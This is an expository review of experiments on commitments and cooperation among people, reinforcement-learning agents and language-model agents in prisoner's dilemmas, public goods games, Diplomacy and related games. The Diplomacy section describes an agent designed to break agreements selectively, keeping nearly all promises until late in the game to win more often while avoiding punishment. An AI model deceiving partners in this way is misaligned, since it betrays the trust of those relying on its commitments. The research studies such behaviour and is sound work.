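A player who thinks ahead could rule out mutual defection. If Column expected it and a payoff of 24, Column could instead promise Row slightly more than 20. Row would then cooperate whatever Column did, and Column could defect and keep almost 40. Charness and colleagues doubted that many participants would reason this way, yet more than half of all choices were cooperative in two of the three games. In Game 3, where cooperation was lowest, this argument rules out mutual defection only after some promises.

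About 68 percent of the pairs of promises were large enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. In each game, people cooperated at least twice as often when the promises were larger than needed as when they were too small.

Promises that were only just large enough had a weaker effect. If both players promise 12 in Game 1 and Column cooperates, Row gets 40 whether Row cooperates or defects. Row therefore gains nothing by risking cooperation, and can reduce Column's payoff by 32 by defecting. Charness and colleagues compare this to refusing an offer of nothing in the ultimatum game, which lets a player punish a selfish partner without losing anything.

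Players cooperated most when they promised each other equal amounts. Among promises that could support cooperation in Game 1, both players cooperated 77 percent of the time when the amounts were equal, 52 percent when the payments narrowed the gap between their payoffs, and 40 percent when the payments widened it. The order was the same in the other games, but the differences were smaller. Game theory alone would not predict these differences, since all these promises allow the same equilibrium.

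Players chose how much to promise. The amount a player promised did not predict whether that player cooperated, but the amount the player was due to receive did. This suggests that the payments themselves changed behaviour, rather than that generous promises came from people who would have cooperated anyway.

The experiment allowed only one kind of promise, a payment for the other player's cooperation. That promise's success does not show whether people would find and use the more exploitative promises that Jackson and Wilkie describe.

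### Pledges that bind one person or everyone

People are more willing to commit when the commitment also binds others. *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) describes a series of studies by Chen and Komorita in which people pledged part of their money to a public good. People contributed up to 73 percent of their money when a pledge bound the whole group to the same amount, but 36 percent when it bound only the person making it.

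The theory predicts the direction of this difference, because a pledge that binds the group gets everyone else to contribute, while one that binds a single person leaves the others free to keep their money. Self-interest doesn't explain why people still pledged over a third when the pledge bound only one person.

### Giving in several rounds

Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), in *Giving Little by Little*, tested Schelling's advice to split a large exchange into small instalments. Their 240 participants played 15 games each, in groups of three that changed from game to game. Each person started a game with six chips worth 10 cents each and could put any number into a group account, but could not take them back. Each of the first 12 chips in the account paid every group member 5 cents.

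Some groups had one round to contribute, and others had four rounds and saw the group's total after each. In half the sessions, each member also received a bonus of 10 cents if the account reached 12 chips.

In theory, the bonus matters because it makes the last chip worth giving. If the account holds 11 chips, giving one more costs a player 10 cents and returns 5 cents without the bonus, but 15 cents with it. In four rounds, each player can therefore give one chip per round and threaten to stop if anyone falls short. Everyone ends up with 90 cents instead of the 60 they started with. This plan can't work in a single round, because no player would give more than two chips to secure the bonus. Without the bonus, self-interested players should give nothing, however many rounds they have. Duffy and colleagues took these predictions from a model by Marx and Matthews.

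| | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average chips given per group, with bonus | 3.02 | 6.51 |
| Groups reaching 12 chips, with bonus | 0 of 300 | 38 of 300 |
| Average chips given per group, no bonus | 2.65 | 5.16 |
| Groups reaching 12 chips, no bonus | 1 of 300 | 18 of 300 |

Having more rounds roughly doubled contributions with or without the bonus, so the new equilibrium cannot be the main reason for the increase. Most groups failed to reach the good equilibrium when it existed, and practice did not help them find it. With four rounds and the bonus, the average group's contribution fell from 8.43 chips in the first five games to 4.97 in the last five.

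Schelling argued that small steps help because they let people test each other's good faith. Some of the evidence fits this. With the bonus, people gave something in 38 percent of cases if another member had given in the previous round, and in 14 percent if nobody else had. But Duffy and colleagues also ran a version with four rounds and no bonus in which players did not learn what the others had given. Contributions were similar to those with feedback and still higher than in a single round, even though players had no way to test each other's good faith.

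Something else about having several chances to give must therefore explain much of the increase. Perhaps people give a little each time someone asks. A program that cares only about its own payoff would not respond this way, so the result may not carry over to software agents. Information can still matter, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiment on imperfect monitoring.

Small first steps can also help when nothing is binding. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had people play the prisoner's dilemma twice with a fixed total at stake, and varied how much of it depended on each play. According to Duffy and colleagues, people cooperated more and earned more when the stakes were split between two plays than when they played once for everything, and starting with the smaller part helped. Players could still defect in the second play whatever they had done in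 the first, so this gain did not come from commitment.

### Contributions that nobody can withdraw

Testing whether irreversibility itself helps requires comparing steps that people can take back with steps that they cannot. Kurzban and colleagues did this with 50 students in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every player had 50 tokens to keep or put into a group account, where each token paid each of the five members a third of its value. Players had 90 seconds to adjust their contributions while watching everyone else's, and only the final amounts counted. In half the groups, players could only increase their contributions, while in the others they could also lower them.

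Average contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but they fell over the ten rounds when players could withdraw tokens and stayed fairly stable when players could not. With only five groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in the averages.

A second experiment, with 100 students, also varied what players could see. Some groups saw only the highest contribution so far, and others only the lowest. Contributions rose over time only when players saw the lowest contribution and could not withdraw tokens. These players knew that everyone had committed to at least the amount shown. In the successful groups, players typically stayed about one token above the minimum, which pushed the minimum up step by step.

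Even this worked in only three of the five groups, which reached contributions of between 60 and 100 percent in the later rounds, while the other two fell below 10 percent. A single person who gives nothing can stop the process, because the minimum then never rises. One participant in a failed group contributed nothing in seven of the ten rounds and explained afterwards that this was the dominant strategy.

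When players could withdraw tokens, some left large contributions on display until the last few seconds and then removed them. These contributions were cheap talk, apparently meant to persuade others to give. The rule against withdrawals made such deception impossible.

Commitments do not always need to be irreversible, though. In *Revocable commitments to public goods provision under the real‐time protocol of play* (Goren, 2004), people could withdraw their contributions at any time, but they still gave considerably more than when everyone chose simultaneously. Each person gave everything or nothing, and the group either obtained the public good or did not, so one person's contribution could be decisive. This gives even a self-interested player a possible reason to leave a contribution in place. By contrast, in the game that Kurzban and colleagues used, a player always earned more by withdrawing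 a token.

### Building up weapons

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) studied how people arm themselves and when they attack. Players could add weapons but never give them up, so the experiment covers the danger that disarmament is meant to remove, but not disarmament itself.

The 228 participants, all students at an Australian university, played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, each player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. In any round, a player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. A strike by the player with more rockets destroyed all the other player's past lottery earnings and 90 percent of their future ones, and left them unable to strike back. If both had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined both players. If the attacker had fewer, it ruined only the attacker.

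Nobody could profit from a strike, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium players buy no rockets and never attack. Many people did both.

| Treatment | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden from the other player | 3 of 29 | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 | AU$2.43 |
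| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and the players can trade | 7 of 26 | AU$3.27 |

Participants took home about AU$31.50 on average. The rates might be very different if a strike killed people, so the comparisons between treatments are more informative than the rates.

When rockets were visible, one player gained a lead in 17 pairs and attacked in 13 of them, nine times at the first opportunity. In the 12 pairs where neither player gained a lead, both bought a rocket every round, at a cost of AU$12 each, and neither attacked. Abbink and colleagues attribute the attacks mainly to the leading player's fear of being overtaken.

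The players who struck had nothing to gain by it, which is a warning for any plan in which one side disarms first and relies on the other's self-interest. But their victims could not retaliate, whereas a player in a well-designed disarmament plan can still retaliate until the other has disarmed. The 12 pairs that stayed level suggest that such a threat can restrain people, although those pairs maintained the threat by arming.

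Hiding the rockets greatly reduced the number of attacks. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one player was ahead at some point, but neither player knew it and neither attacked. Disarmament, however, requires a player to see what the other has given up. The experiment therefore supports Coe and Vaynman's concern that inspections can make an attack more tempting, but it did not test the benefit of inspections, because its players had no agreement to verify.

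Trade also reduced strikes, from 70 percent of pairs to 27 percent. In each round, the two players could bargain over how to divide AU$7. If they agreed, each received their share instead of their lottery earnings. They nearly always reached a deal, usually an equal split, but a strike ended all further trade. Strikes may have fallen because they now cost the attacker more, or because a minute of bargaining each round made the players less afraid of each other. Spending on rockets did not fall.

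## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

In the experiments with people, many participants cooperated even when it could only cost them money. Reinforcement learning agents start without this habit. They are programs that try out actions and gradually come to choose those that earn more reward. If an agent's reward is only its own payoff, it has no reason to cooperate except to increase that payoff, so experiments with these agents come closer to showing how a commitment device affects purely self-interested behavior.

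### Why independent learners defect

In the simplest design, each agent learns independently and treats the others as part of its surroundings. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent that raises its probability of defecting by 0.1 increases its expected reward by 0.1, whatever the other agent does. Policy gradient methods estimate this effect from experience and adjust the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase its reward.

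Both agents face the same slope, so both defect more and more. If they start by defecting half the time, each agent's expected reward falls from 2 to 1 as they learn, because each loses three times as much from the other's change as it gains from its own. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that such learners reliably reach the Nash equilibrium of a social dilemma in practice, though no theorem guarantees it.

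### Alliances against a third player

Hughes and colleagues studied games in which three players compete for a fixed total. Two players can often gain by working together against the third, but each may be tempted to betray the other or may fear betrayal.

In Odd One Out, for example, three players each choose A or B. A player who chooses differently from the other two wins 1, and if all three choose the same, each gets 1/3. Suppose the third player always chooses A. If the first two both choose B, the third player wins 1 and they get nothing, but neither can do better by switching to A alone. If only one of them chooses B, that player gets 1 instead of the 1/3 that A would yield. In simulations, policy gradient learners moved towards always choosing B. If each had chosen A three-quarters of the time, they would have averaged 3/8.

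In 54 percent of 1,000 randomly generated games with three players and two actions, the third player could adopt a policy that left the other two in a social dilemma.

The main experiment used a game called Gifting, in which three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins 1, and players who tie share it. Giving away a chip only helps a rival, so there is an equilibrium in which everyone always discards and each player gets 1/3. But two players who exchanged chips would get 1/2 each, and the third would get nothing.

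Three independent learners soon stopped giving chips. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one of them with a program that copied the first learner's behaviour, the first learner began to give chips and shared the win. The learners could respond to a partner that already reciprocated, but they did not develop reciprocity among themselves.

Contracts solved this problem. On every turn, each player could propose a contract that named a partner, an action for the partner and an action of its own in return. If two players proposed the same contract, the game allowed them only the agreed actions. Two learners with this ability consistently shared the win against one without it. When all three could sign contracts, they competed for partners and discarded fewer chips. Across 50 games, players who signed more contracts to give chips also collected more chips.

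Hughes and colleagues then replaced the blocked actions with a fine. A player who signed a contract had six steps to carry it out and lost 1 for failing, as much as the reward for winning outright. At first, agents learned not to sign anything. They acted almost at random early in training, so they often broke their contracts and came to associate signing with fines. By the time they could have kept a contract, they had stopped offering any. The researchers solved this by making agents offer randomly chosen contracts with a probability of at least one half during training. The agents first learned to sign agreements to discard, and later agreements to give. They still gave less than under binding contracts, probably because partners did not always comply.

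These contracts helped two players at the expense of a third. Since the total payoff was fixed, no contract could have made all three better off. The results are still relevant to ordinary social dilemmas, because the two allies had to overcome the same temptation to betray each other and the same fear of being betrayed.

### Agreements in Diplomacy

Two years later, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) tested agreements in a larger experiment. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and choose their moves simultaneously. The agents had already learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. They stopped learning before programmed negotiation methods were added, so the experiment shows how much agreements help skilled players, but not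 whether agents would learn to make them.

The agents could make two kinds of agreement, each lasting one turn. In a peace agreement, two players promised not to move into each other's provinces or supply centres, or to help anyone else do so, but could otherwise move as they liked. The other kind specified every move that both players would make. An agent compared possible agreements of this second kind by simulating what might happen next, and looked for the one that maximized the product of the two players' gains over having no agreement. This product favours balanced deals. For example, gains of 2 and 2 score 4, while gains of 3 and 1 score 3.

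When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not. With peace agreements, the largest advantage was 56 percent. The advantage grew with the number of agents that could negotiate, since each then had more possible partners.

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. The more sophisticated type assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and chose its best move accordingly. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

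Agents that refused to negotiate again with anyone who had broken an agreement greatly reduced the advantage of cheating and sometimes eliminated it. A stronger defence was to punish the cheat for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximized the punisher's chance of winning minus the cheat's. When most players did this, cheats won less often than the agents that punished them.

An agent could still profit by breaking agreements selectively. Kramár and colleagues designed one that broke an agreement only when the immediate gain was large enough and its opponents were weak enough, and tuned both thresholds against six punishing agents. With peace agreements, it kept 99.8 percent of its promises and won 1.7 percent more often than its opponents. In games where it cheated, it waited on average until turn 82 of about 101, and won 53 percent of the time.

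This resembles the last-step problem in gradual disarmament, since a player has less reason to comply once others can no longer respond. Most agreements held because the length of the game was uncertain and players could still retaliate, but the result was only close to an equilibrium. Punishing also lowered the punishers' own payoffs, so agents that continued to learn might have stopped doing it.

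### Proposing, committing and acting

The fullest attempt to make agents learn the whole process is the work of Zhu and colleagues. Their agents learn what to offer, what to accept and what to do without an agreement. They play a Markov commitment game, in which each step has three stages:

1. Every agent sees the current state of the game and proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
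3. If all agents commit, the game makes them carry out their proposals. If even one refuses, everyone chooses freely.

Each agent proposes only its own part of the plan, so the agents do not have to suggest the same contract, as in Gifting. They also don't have to reveal how they would respond to other proposals, as players must when their commitments depend on each other's commitment rules.

In the prisoner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both agents to propose cooperation, commit only if the other has proposed cooperation too, and defect if there is no agreement. With the payoffs used earlier, each then gets 3. If an agent proposed defection instead, the other would refuse to commit, and the first would get 1. Unlike a player who gives up Defect first, an agent that proposes cooperation takes no risk, because it can still refuse to commit after seeing the other's proposal.

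### Learning what others will accept

An agent's best proposal depends on how the others will respond. Suppose that Column proposes cooperation, Row is willing to commit to anything, and both defect if they don't agree. Column commits with probability c if Row proposes cooperation and with probability d if Row proposes defection. Row's expected payoff is then 1 + 2c from proposing cooperation and 1 + 3d from proposing defection.

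At the start of training, Column might commit half the time, whichever action Row proposes. Row would then get 2 on average by proposing cooperation and 2.5 by proposing defection. But Column gets 0 instead of 1 whenever it commits to being exploited, so it learns to refuse, and d falls. Column also learns to accept mutual cooperation, so c rises. Row does better by proposing cooperation once 2c exceeds 3d.

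An independent learner could discover this only by trying different proposals and observing the rewards. With Zhu and colleagues' method, differentiable commitment learning, Row can calculate how a small change in its own proposal would change Column's probability of committing, because Column's commitment policy is a mathematical function of the proposals. Row then combines this with the difference that an agreement would make to its own reward. The gradient Row uses to adjust its proposals therefore passes through Column's decision.

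A small change in a proposal usually doesn't alter a yes-or-no decision, so the decision provides no useful gradient for training. Zhu and colleagues therefore train with a smooth approximation of the decision, based on the Gumbel-Softmax distribution.

Each agent also estimates the value of every combination of actions, rather than just its own actions. In a one-step game, this estimate stays correct when the other agent changes its policy, unlike an independent learner's estimate, because the reward from cooperating depends on how often the other agent cooperates. In longer games, even the value of a combination of actions depends on what all the agents do later.

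In one version of the method, agents have direct access to each other's policies. In a decentralized version, each agent estimates the others' policies by observing their actions and rewards. This is more realistic, but rivals who conceal what they want would not reveal their rewards.

### A penalty for one-sided proposals

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the Markov commitment game, just as refusing to disarm remains one in a disarmament game. Agents that rarely make acceptable proposals may therefore never discover a better outcome. To help them, Zhu and colleagues require that carrying out the proposals give every agent, on average, at least as much as acting without an agreement. They call this constraint incentive compatibility. During training, an agent incurs a penalty equal to any shortfall, whether its own or another agent's.

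Suppose Row proposes cooperation with probability x and Column with probability y. If they don't carry out their proposals, both defect and get 1. If they do, Row gets 1 − x + 3y on average and Column gets 1 − y + 3x. When x is 0.2 and y is 0.8, Column would get 0.8, which is 0.2 less than if both defected. Raising x by 0.05 would reduce this shortfall by 0.15, so the penalty pushes Row to propose cooperation more often.

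The constraint does not penalize two agents that always propose defection, so it does not rule out the bad equilibrium. But it discourages one-sided offers, which makes the agents more likely to come across a deal they both want to accept.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the agents remain self-interested because they can always refuse a deal. But the penalty makes each agent's proposals depend partly on what others would gain. A designer who cared only about one agent's reward would add the penalty only if they believed it helped that agent find acceptable deals.

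### Results against other methods

Zhu and colleagues compared their agents with independent learners and with agents that could use payment contracts or a mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma test, each agent received −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected, while a lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator −3. They trained each method for 10,000 iterations and averaged the results over ten runs.

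| Method | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Differentiable commitment learning | Mutual cooperation |
| Mediator without a constraint | Second-best total payoff |
| Mediator with a constraint | Did not settle on cooperation or defection |
| Payment contracts | Mutual defection |
| Independent learning | Mutual defection |

The decentralized version also reached mutual cooperation, though its results fluctuated more at first. In both versions, the agents learned to cooperate under an agreement, while their probability of cooperating without one fell to zero. They also learned to refuse an agreement when they had proposed cooperation and the other agent had proposed defection, which protects them from a partner that always proposes defection.

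In a second test, two agents moved back and forth along a line of four positions for 16 steps. For each step an agent took towards the opposite end, it gained 1 point per turn and the other lost 2. Differentiable commitment learning taught the agents to stay near their own ends, where both got 0. The other methods did not reach this outcome.

A third test used a game in which no agreement about a single round could benefit both agents:

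| | Column plays A1 | Column plays A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Row plays A2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does better playing A2 whatever the other does, so both play it and get 0. If they took turns playing A1, each would average 0.5. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to alternate.

These results show that the commitment stage and the new learning method work together in small games, but not which of the two is responsible. The independent learners played the original prisoner's dilemma, in which defection is always better, while the new agents played a version with a commitment stage. A fairer test of the learning method would also have independent learners play the version with commitments, where they might learn to cooperate too, perhaps more slowly.

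Zhu and colleagues also tested larger groups in a public goods game, with the constraint on proposals in place. Agents agreed on a plan more than 99 percent of the time in groups of two, three, five and ten. They conclude that the method scales well, but training took 32 hours for ten agents and 4 hours for two.

The total payoffs are less encouraging. In such a game, the group's contributions are usually multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among all the agents. If each agent can contribute up to 1, every full contribution adds 0.5 to the total payoff. In a group of five, four contributors would each gain 4 × 1.5/5 − 1 = 0.2, so they would accept a plan with one free rider rather than have no agreement. With only three contributors, each would lose 0.1 and refuse.

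| Agents | Total if all contribute | Fewest contributors who would still gain | Total with that many contributors | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.491 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.989 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.659 |

The reported totals are close to what we would expect if nearly as many agents were free riding as the others would tolerate. The right to refuse an agreement protects each agent from being worse off than without one, but it does not ensure that the group chooses the best agreement.

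### Binding payments

Agents can also commit to payments instead of actions. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) developed this approach in *Get It in Writing*, partly because of a limitation in the contracts that Hughes and colleagues used. In the game Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if someone removes waste from a nearby river. Removing waste earns nothing, so an agent has no reason to sign a contract that only requires it to clean. An agent that wants to eat apples can solve this by offering to pay another agent for each piece of waste it removes.

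One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. The game then makes the contract's payments automatically, so agents can still choose any action but cannot avoid the resulting payments. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents have full information and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward.

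However, the proposer can take the whole gain, because the others will accept as long as they do no worse than without a contract. The guarantee also fails if two or more agents can make proposals, since an agent may then improve its bargaining position by manipulating what happens after a refusal.

Learning to use contracts is difficult because an agent cannot tell how good a contract is until the others have learned to respond to it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore divide training into two phases. For the first 90% of training, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to act under each. They then stop changing how they play and learn which contracts to propose and accept.

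The experiments covered five games, with two, four or eight agents and five training runs for each method. Agents with contracts reached the highest possible total in the prisoner's dilemma for all three group sizes. Agents that learned separately did far worse, as did agents that could give each other part of their reward without a contract. A gift always lowers the giver's own reward, so the ability to give does not by itself change a game's Nash equilibria.

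In the more complex games, the two-phase method nearly always did at least as well as a single program controlling all the agents, and sometimes much better, because that program had to search a huge number of combined actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning with contracts did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents, but it did better than the two-phase method in a simple public goods game. The one clear failure was a two-agent apple-harvesting game, where agents that learned separately got the highest total reward. The two agents had enough space to stay out of each other's way, so there was little conflict for a contract to resolve.

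In another game, several cars block an ambulance. The ambulance loses 100 points for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1. The group does best if the cars let the ambulance through, but the cars would lose points by doing so. The ambulance can offer to pay each car according to how far the car stays behind it. With such contracts, the agents did about as well as the program that controlled them all.

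Christoffersen and colleagues decided in advance what each contract would reward or punish, so the agents chose only the amount. In Cleanup, for instance, an agent could offer between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste cleaned up. They acknowledge that this approach would not scale to situations where designers don't know what causes the problem.

This may help explain why payment contracts ended in mutual defection when Zhu and colleagues tested them. They used Christoffersen's released code and attributed the failure to the lack of a specially chosen set of contracts and handwritten rules. A contract that made a lone defector pay the other agent 1.5 would have given both agents a reason to cooperate, so payment contracts could have worked in principle. The two sets of results suggest that success depends heavily on how researchers set up the contracts and the training.

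Payments also require a reward that agents can transfer. Zhu and colleagues avoid this requirement. Their agents take turns, which shows that commitments to actions can sometimes spread a burden without payment, provided the commitments last for more than one round. Such commitments would not help the ambulance, because it meets the cars only once and cannot offer them a favour later.

### Learned mediators

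In 2023, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev introduced a mediator that learns how to act for the agents that delegate to it. The mediator learns to maximize the agents' total reward. Each agent learns from its own reward and may act independently instead of delegating. An optional constraint is meant to ensure that agents have no reason to leave the mediator.

When Zhu and colleagues tested this mediator in the prisoner's dilemma, the constraint made the results worse. They suggest that inaccurate estimates of the agents' rewards misled the mediator, and that the constantly changing weight on the constraint may have made training unstable. In theory, a simple fixed mediator is enough to produce cooperation in this game, so the hard part was learning the right plan while the agents were still learning whether to delegate.

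### Populations that copy success

Evolutionary simulations replace individual learning with imitation, so that successful strategies spread through a population. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) simulated 100 players who could agree to a costly but non-binding commitment before playing. They could then cooperate, defect or leave, and if either left, both received a fixed payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The option to leave made players somewhat more willing to commit, but most then left, and cooperation almost disappeared once the commitment had even a small cost. An outside institution could reward players for keeping a commitment, but the model had no fine for breaking one. When the payoff for leaving was low, a reward above about 0.75 for committed players who cooperated made cooperation widespread,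 even though a player could still gain 1 by defecting, before counting the reward. If the institution also rewarded committed players who left, some committed only to collect the reward and leave. However, this looser rule sometimes produced a higher total payoff when leaving was valuable and the institution had the budget for only small rewards. Cooperation in these simulations depended mostly on the outside reward, since the commitment by itself did not stop anyone from defecting.

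### Giving up actions in turns

No published experiment appears to have learning agents take turns permanently removing their own actions, as Deng and Conitzer propose. The closest is Kramár and colleagues' experiment with peace agreements in Diplomacy, which rule out certain moves and leave players free to choose among the rest. But both players accept the restriction at the same time, it lasts only one turn, and the agents did not learn when to accept it.

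A disarmament game would be easy to program, since the contracts in Gifting already worked by blocking actions, but it could be much harder for agents to learn. In the Extended Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Row first gives up Defect and Column then does the same. Early in training, Column might choose at random among its three actions. Row's average payoff would then be about 1.83 from defecting but only 1.03 from cooperating, so giving up Defect would lower its average payoff by about 0.8.

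Column would not respond correctly at first either. If Row had given up Defect but still chose at random between Cooperate and Painful, Column would average 2.25 by defecting and 1.55 by giving up Defect and cooperating. Column has a reason to disarm only after Row has learned to answer defection with Painful, and Row has a reason to disarm only after Column has learned to follow.

By then, Row might have stopped giving up Defect, so neither agent would get the practice it needed. The agents in Gifting stopped signing contracts for much the same reason. Forcing agents to give up actions occasionally during training, as Hughes and colleagues forced theirs to offer contracts, might solve this problem too.

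## Experiments with language model agents

Reinforcement learning agents have to learn by trial and error how a contract or a mediator can help them, and researchers usually build them for one such device. A language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game in plain English and start playing, so researchers can test the same agent with several devices and compare the results. However, the models' training data also includes a lot of writing about game theory, which could affect the results.

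In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (2023), Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues made an early attempt to have language model agents use contracts. In *Get It Cooperating* (2024), Yan, Hu and colleagues gave agents commitment devices in several games. Flashbots, a blockchain organisation where one of the researchers worked, published a summary of the project, *FRP-38*. According to the summary, the agents ran on Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and used the devices skilfully to get better outcomes. The paper concludes more cautiously that the devices can help, but that the underlying models would have to improve before agents did well in complex, realistic games.

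### Comparing devices on the same models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0.
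- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep 1 point or contribute it. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2.
- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to put more money into a business while its owner decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the owner shares, each gets 10. If the investor invests and the owner keeps everything, the owner gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If the investor holds back and the owner keeps everything, each gets 4.

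In each game the only equilibrium is bad for everyone. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, both sellers would like to charge 5, but each gains by charging slightly less than the other, which drives both prices down to 2.

The models played each game in its original form and then with one of four kinds of device. Under repetition, they had an 80 percent chance after each round of playing the same partner again, and they saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round but saw each new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The other two were mediators and payment contracts, which the models designed themselves.

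Tewolde and colleagues tried every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They put the payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The table shows their results for each game, converted to this scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
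| No device | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a device, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in the two-player games.

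Contracts' lead over mediation comes mostly from the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did better than either. Repetition was much less effective in the public goods game, perhaps because a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider also hurts the third player.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, in which the mechanisms ranked very differently. The payoff for mutual cooperation was 5, and the models averaged 4.96 and 4.89 under the two versions of reputation but only 4.33 under contracts. Players in a stag hunt need only assurance that others will cooperate, which a record of past behaviour can provide. In the other four games, at least one player is tempted to defect even against a cooperator, so a good record is less reassuring.

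### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium, and some other combination of actions would give every player a strictly higher payoff. Tewolde and colleagues prove that players can get those higher payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under mediation, contracts, repetition or the fuller version of reputation. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. For simple reputation, and for players who see only a few past rounds, as in the experiments, they prove the weaker result that some Nash equilibrium has these payoffs.

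All the proofs rely on the same kind of threat as the folk theorem for repeated games. If anyone departs from the better combination, the players return to the original equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each round of punishment. If the game has an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, the defector would lose about 1.95 on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51) from even three rounds of punishment.

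A contract can achieve the same result in a single round. For example, if each player must pay the other 2 when the other cooperates, each gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

According to the theorem, these devices are equally capable of supporting cooperation, yet average payoffs ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. Players may not find a good equilibrium even when one is proven to exist, and universal defection remains an equilibrium under every device.

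The devices differ in how much a player must guess about the others, which probably explains much of the gap. Under a good contract, a player who has seen everyone sign only has to compare two payoffs. Under repetition, a player must expect its partner to reward cooperation and punish defection. Reputation requires a whole population to judge past behaviour in compatible ways, since a player who defected may have been punishing someone else.

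The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasoning, and it found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 percent of decisions under reputation, more than under any other device. The models also cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no record.

Under simple reputation, a longer expected future seemed to lower scores in the prisoner's dilemma. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 percent, although in theory a higher chance should make cooperation easier to sustain. In the same game, both versions of reputation worked better when the models saw two past rounds than when they saw three or four. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly, which would explain the second result,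 but they offer no such explanation for the first. They also note that people in an earlier experiment tended to give more when help came back through third parties than when it came directly from the person they had helped.

### Writing and choosing the agreements

Under mediation, each model proposed what the mediator would do for each possible number of delegating players. Under contracts, each model proposed a payment that the other players would make or receive for each action. The models then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and a random draw settled ties. A winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it, but each player could decide separately whether to delegate to a winning mediator.

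A single mistake can ruin a proposal. For example, if a mediator cooperates for both players when both delegate, but also cooperates for a player who delegates alone, each player can get 3 by defecting instead of delegating if the other delegates.

Most proposals avoided such mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, between 80 and 89 percent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was roughly 22 percent lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o and one other model in each game often proposed mediators that failed to do this. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as did 81 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, with Claude's contracts supporting cooperation 83 percent of the time and those of the other models between 50 and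 67 percent.

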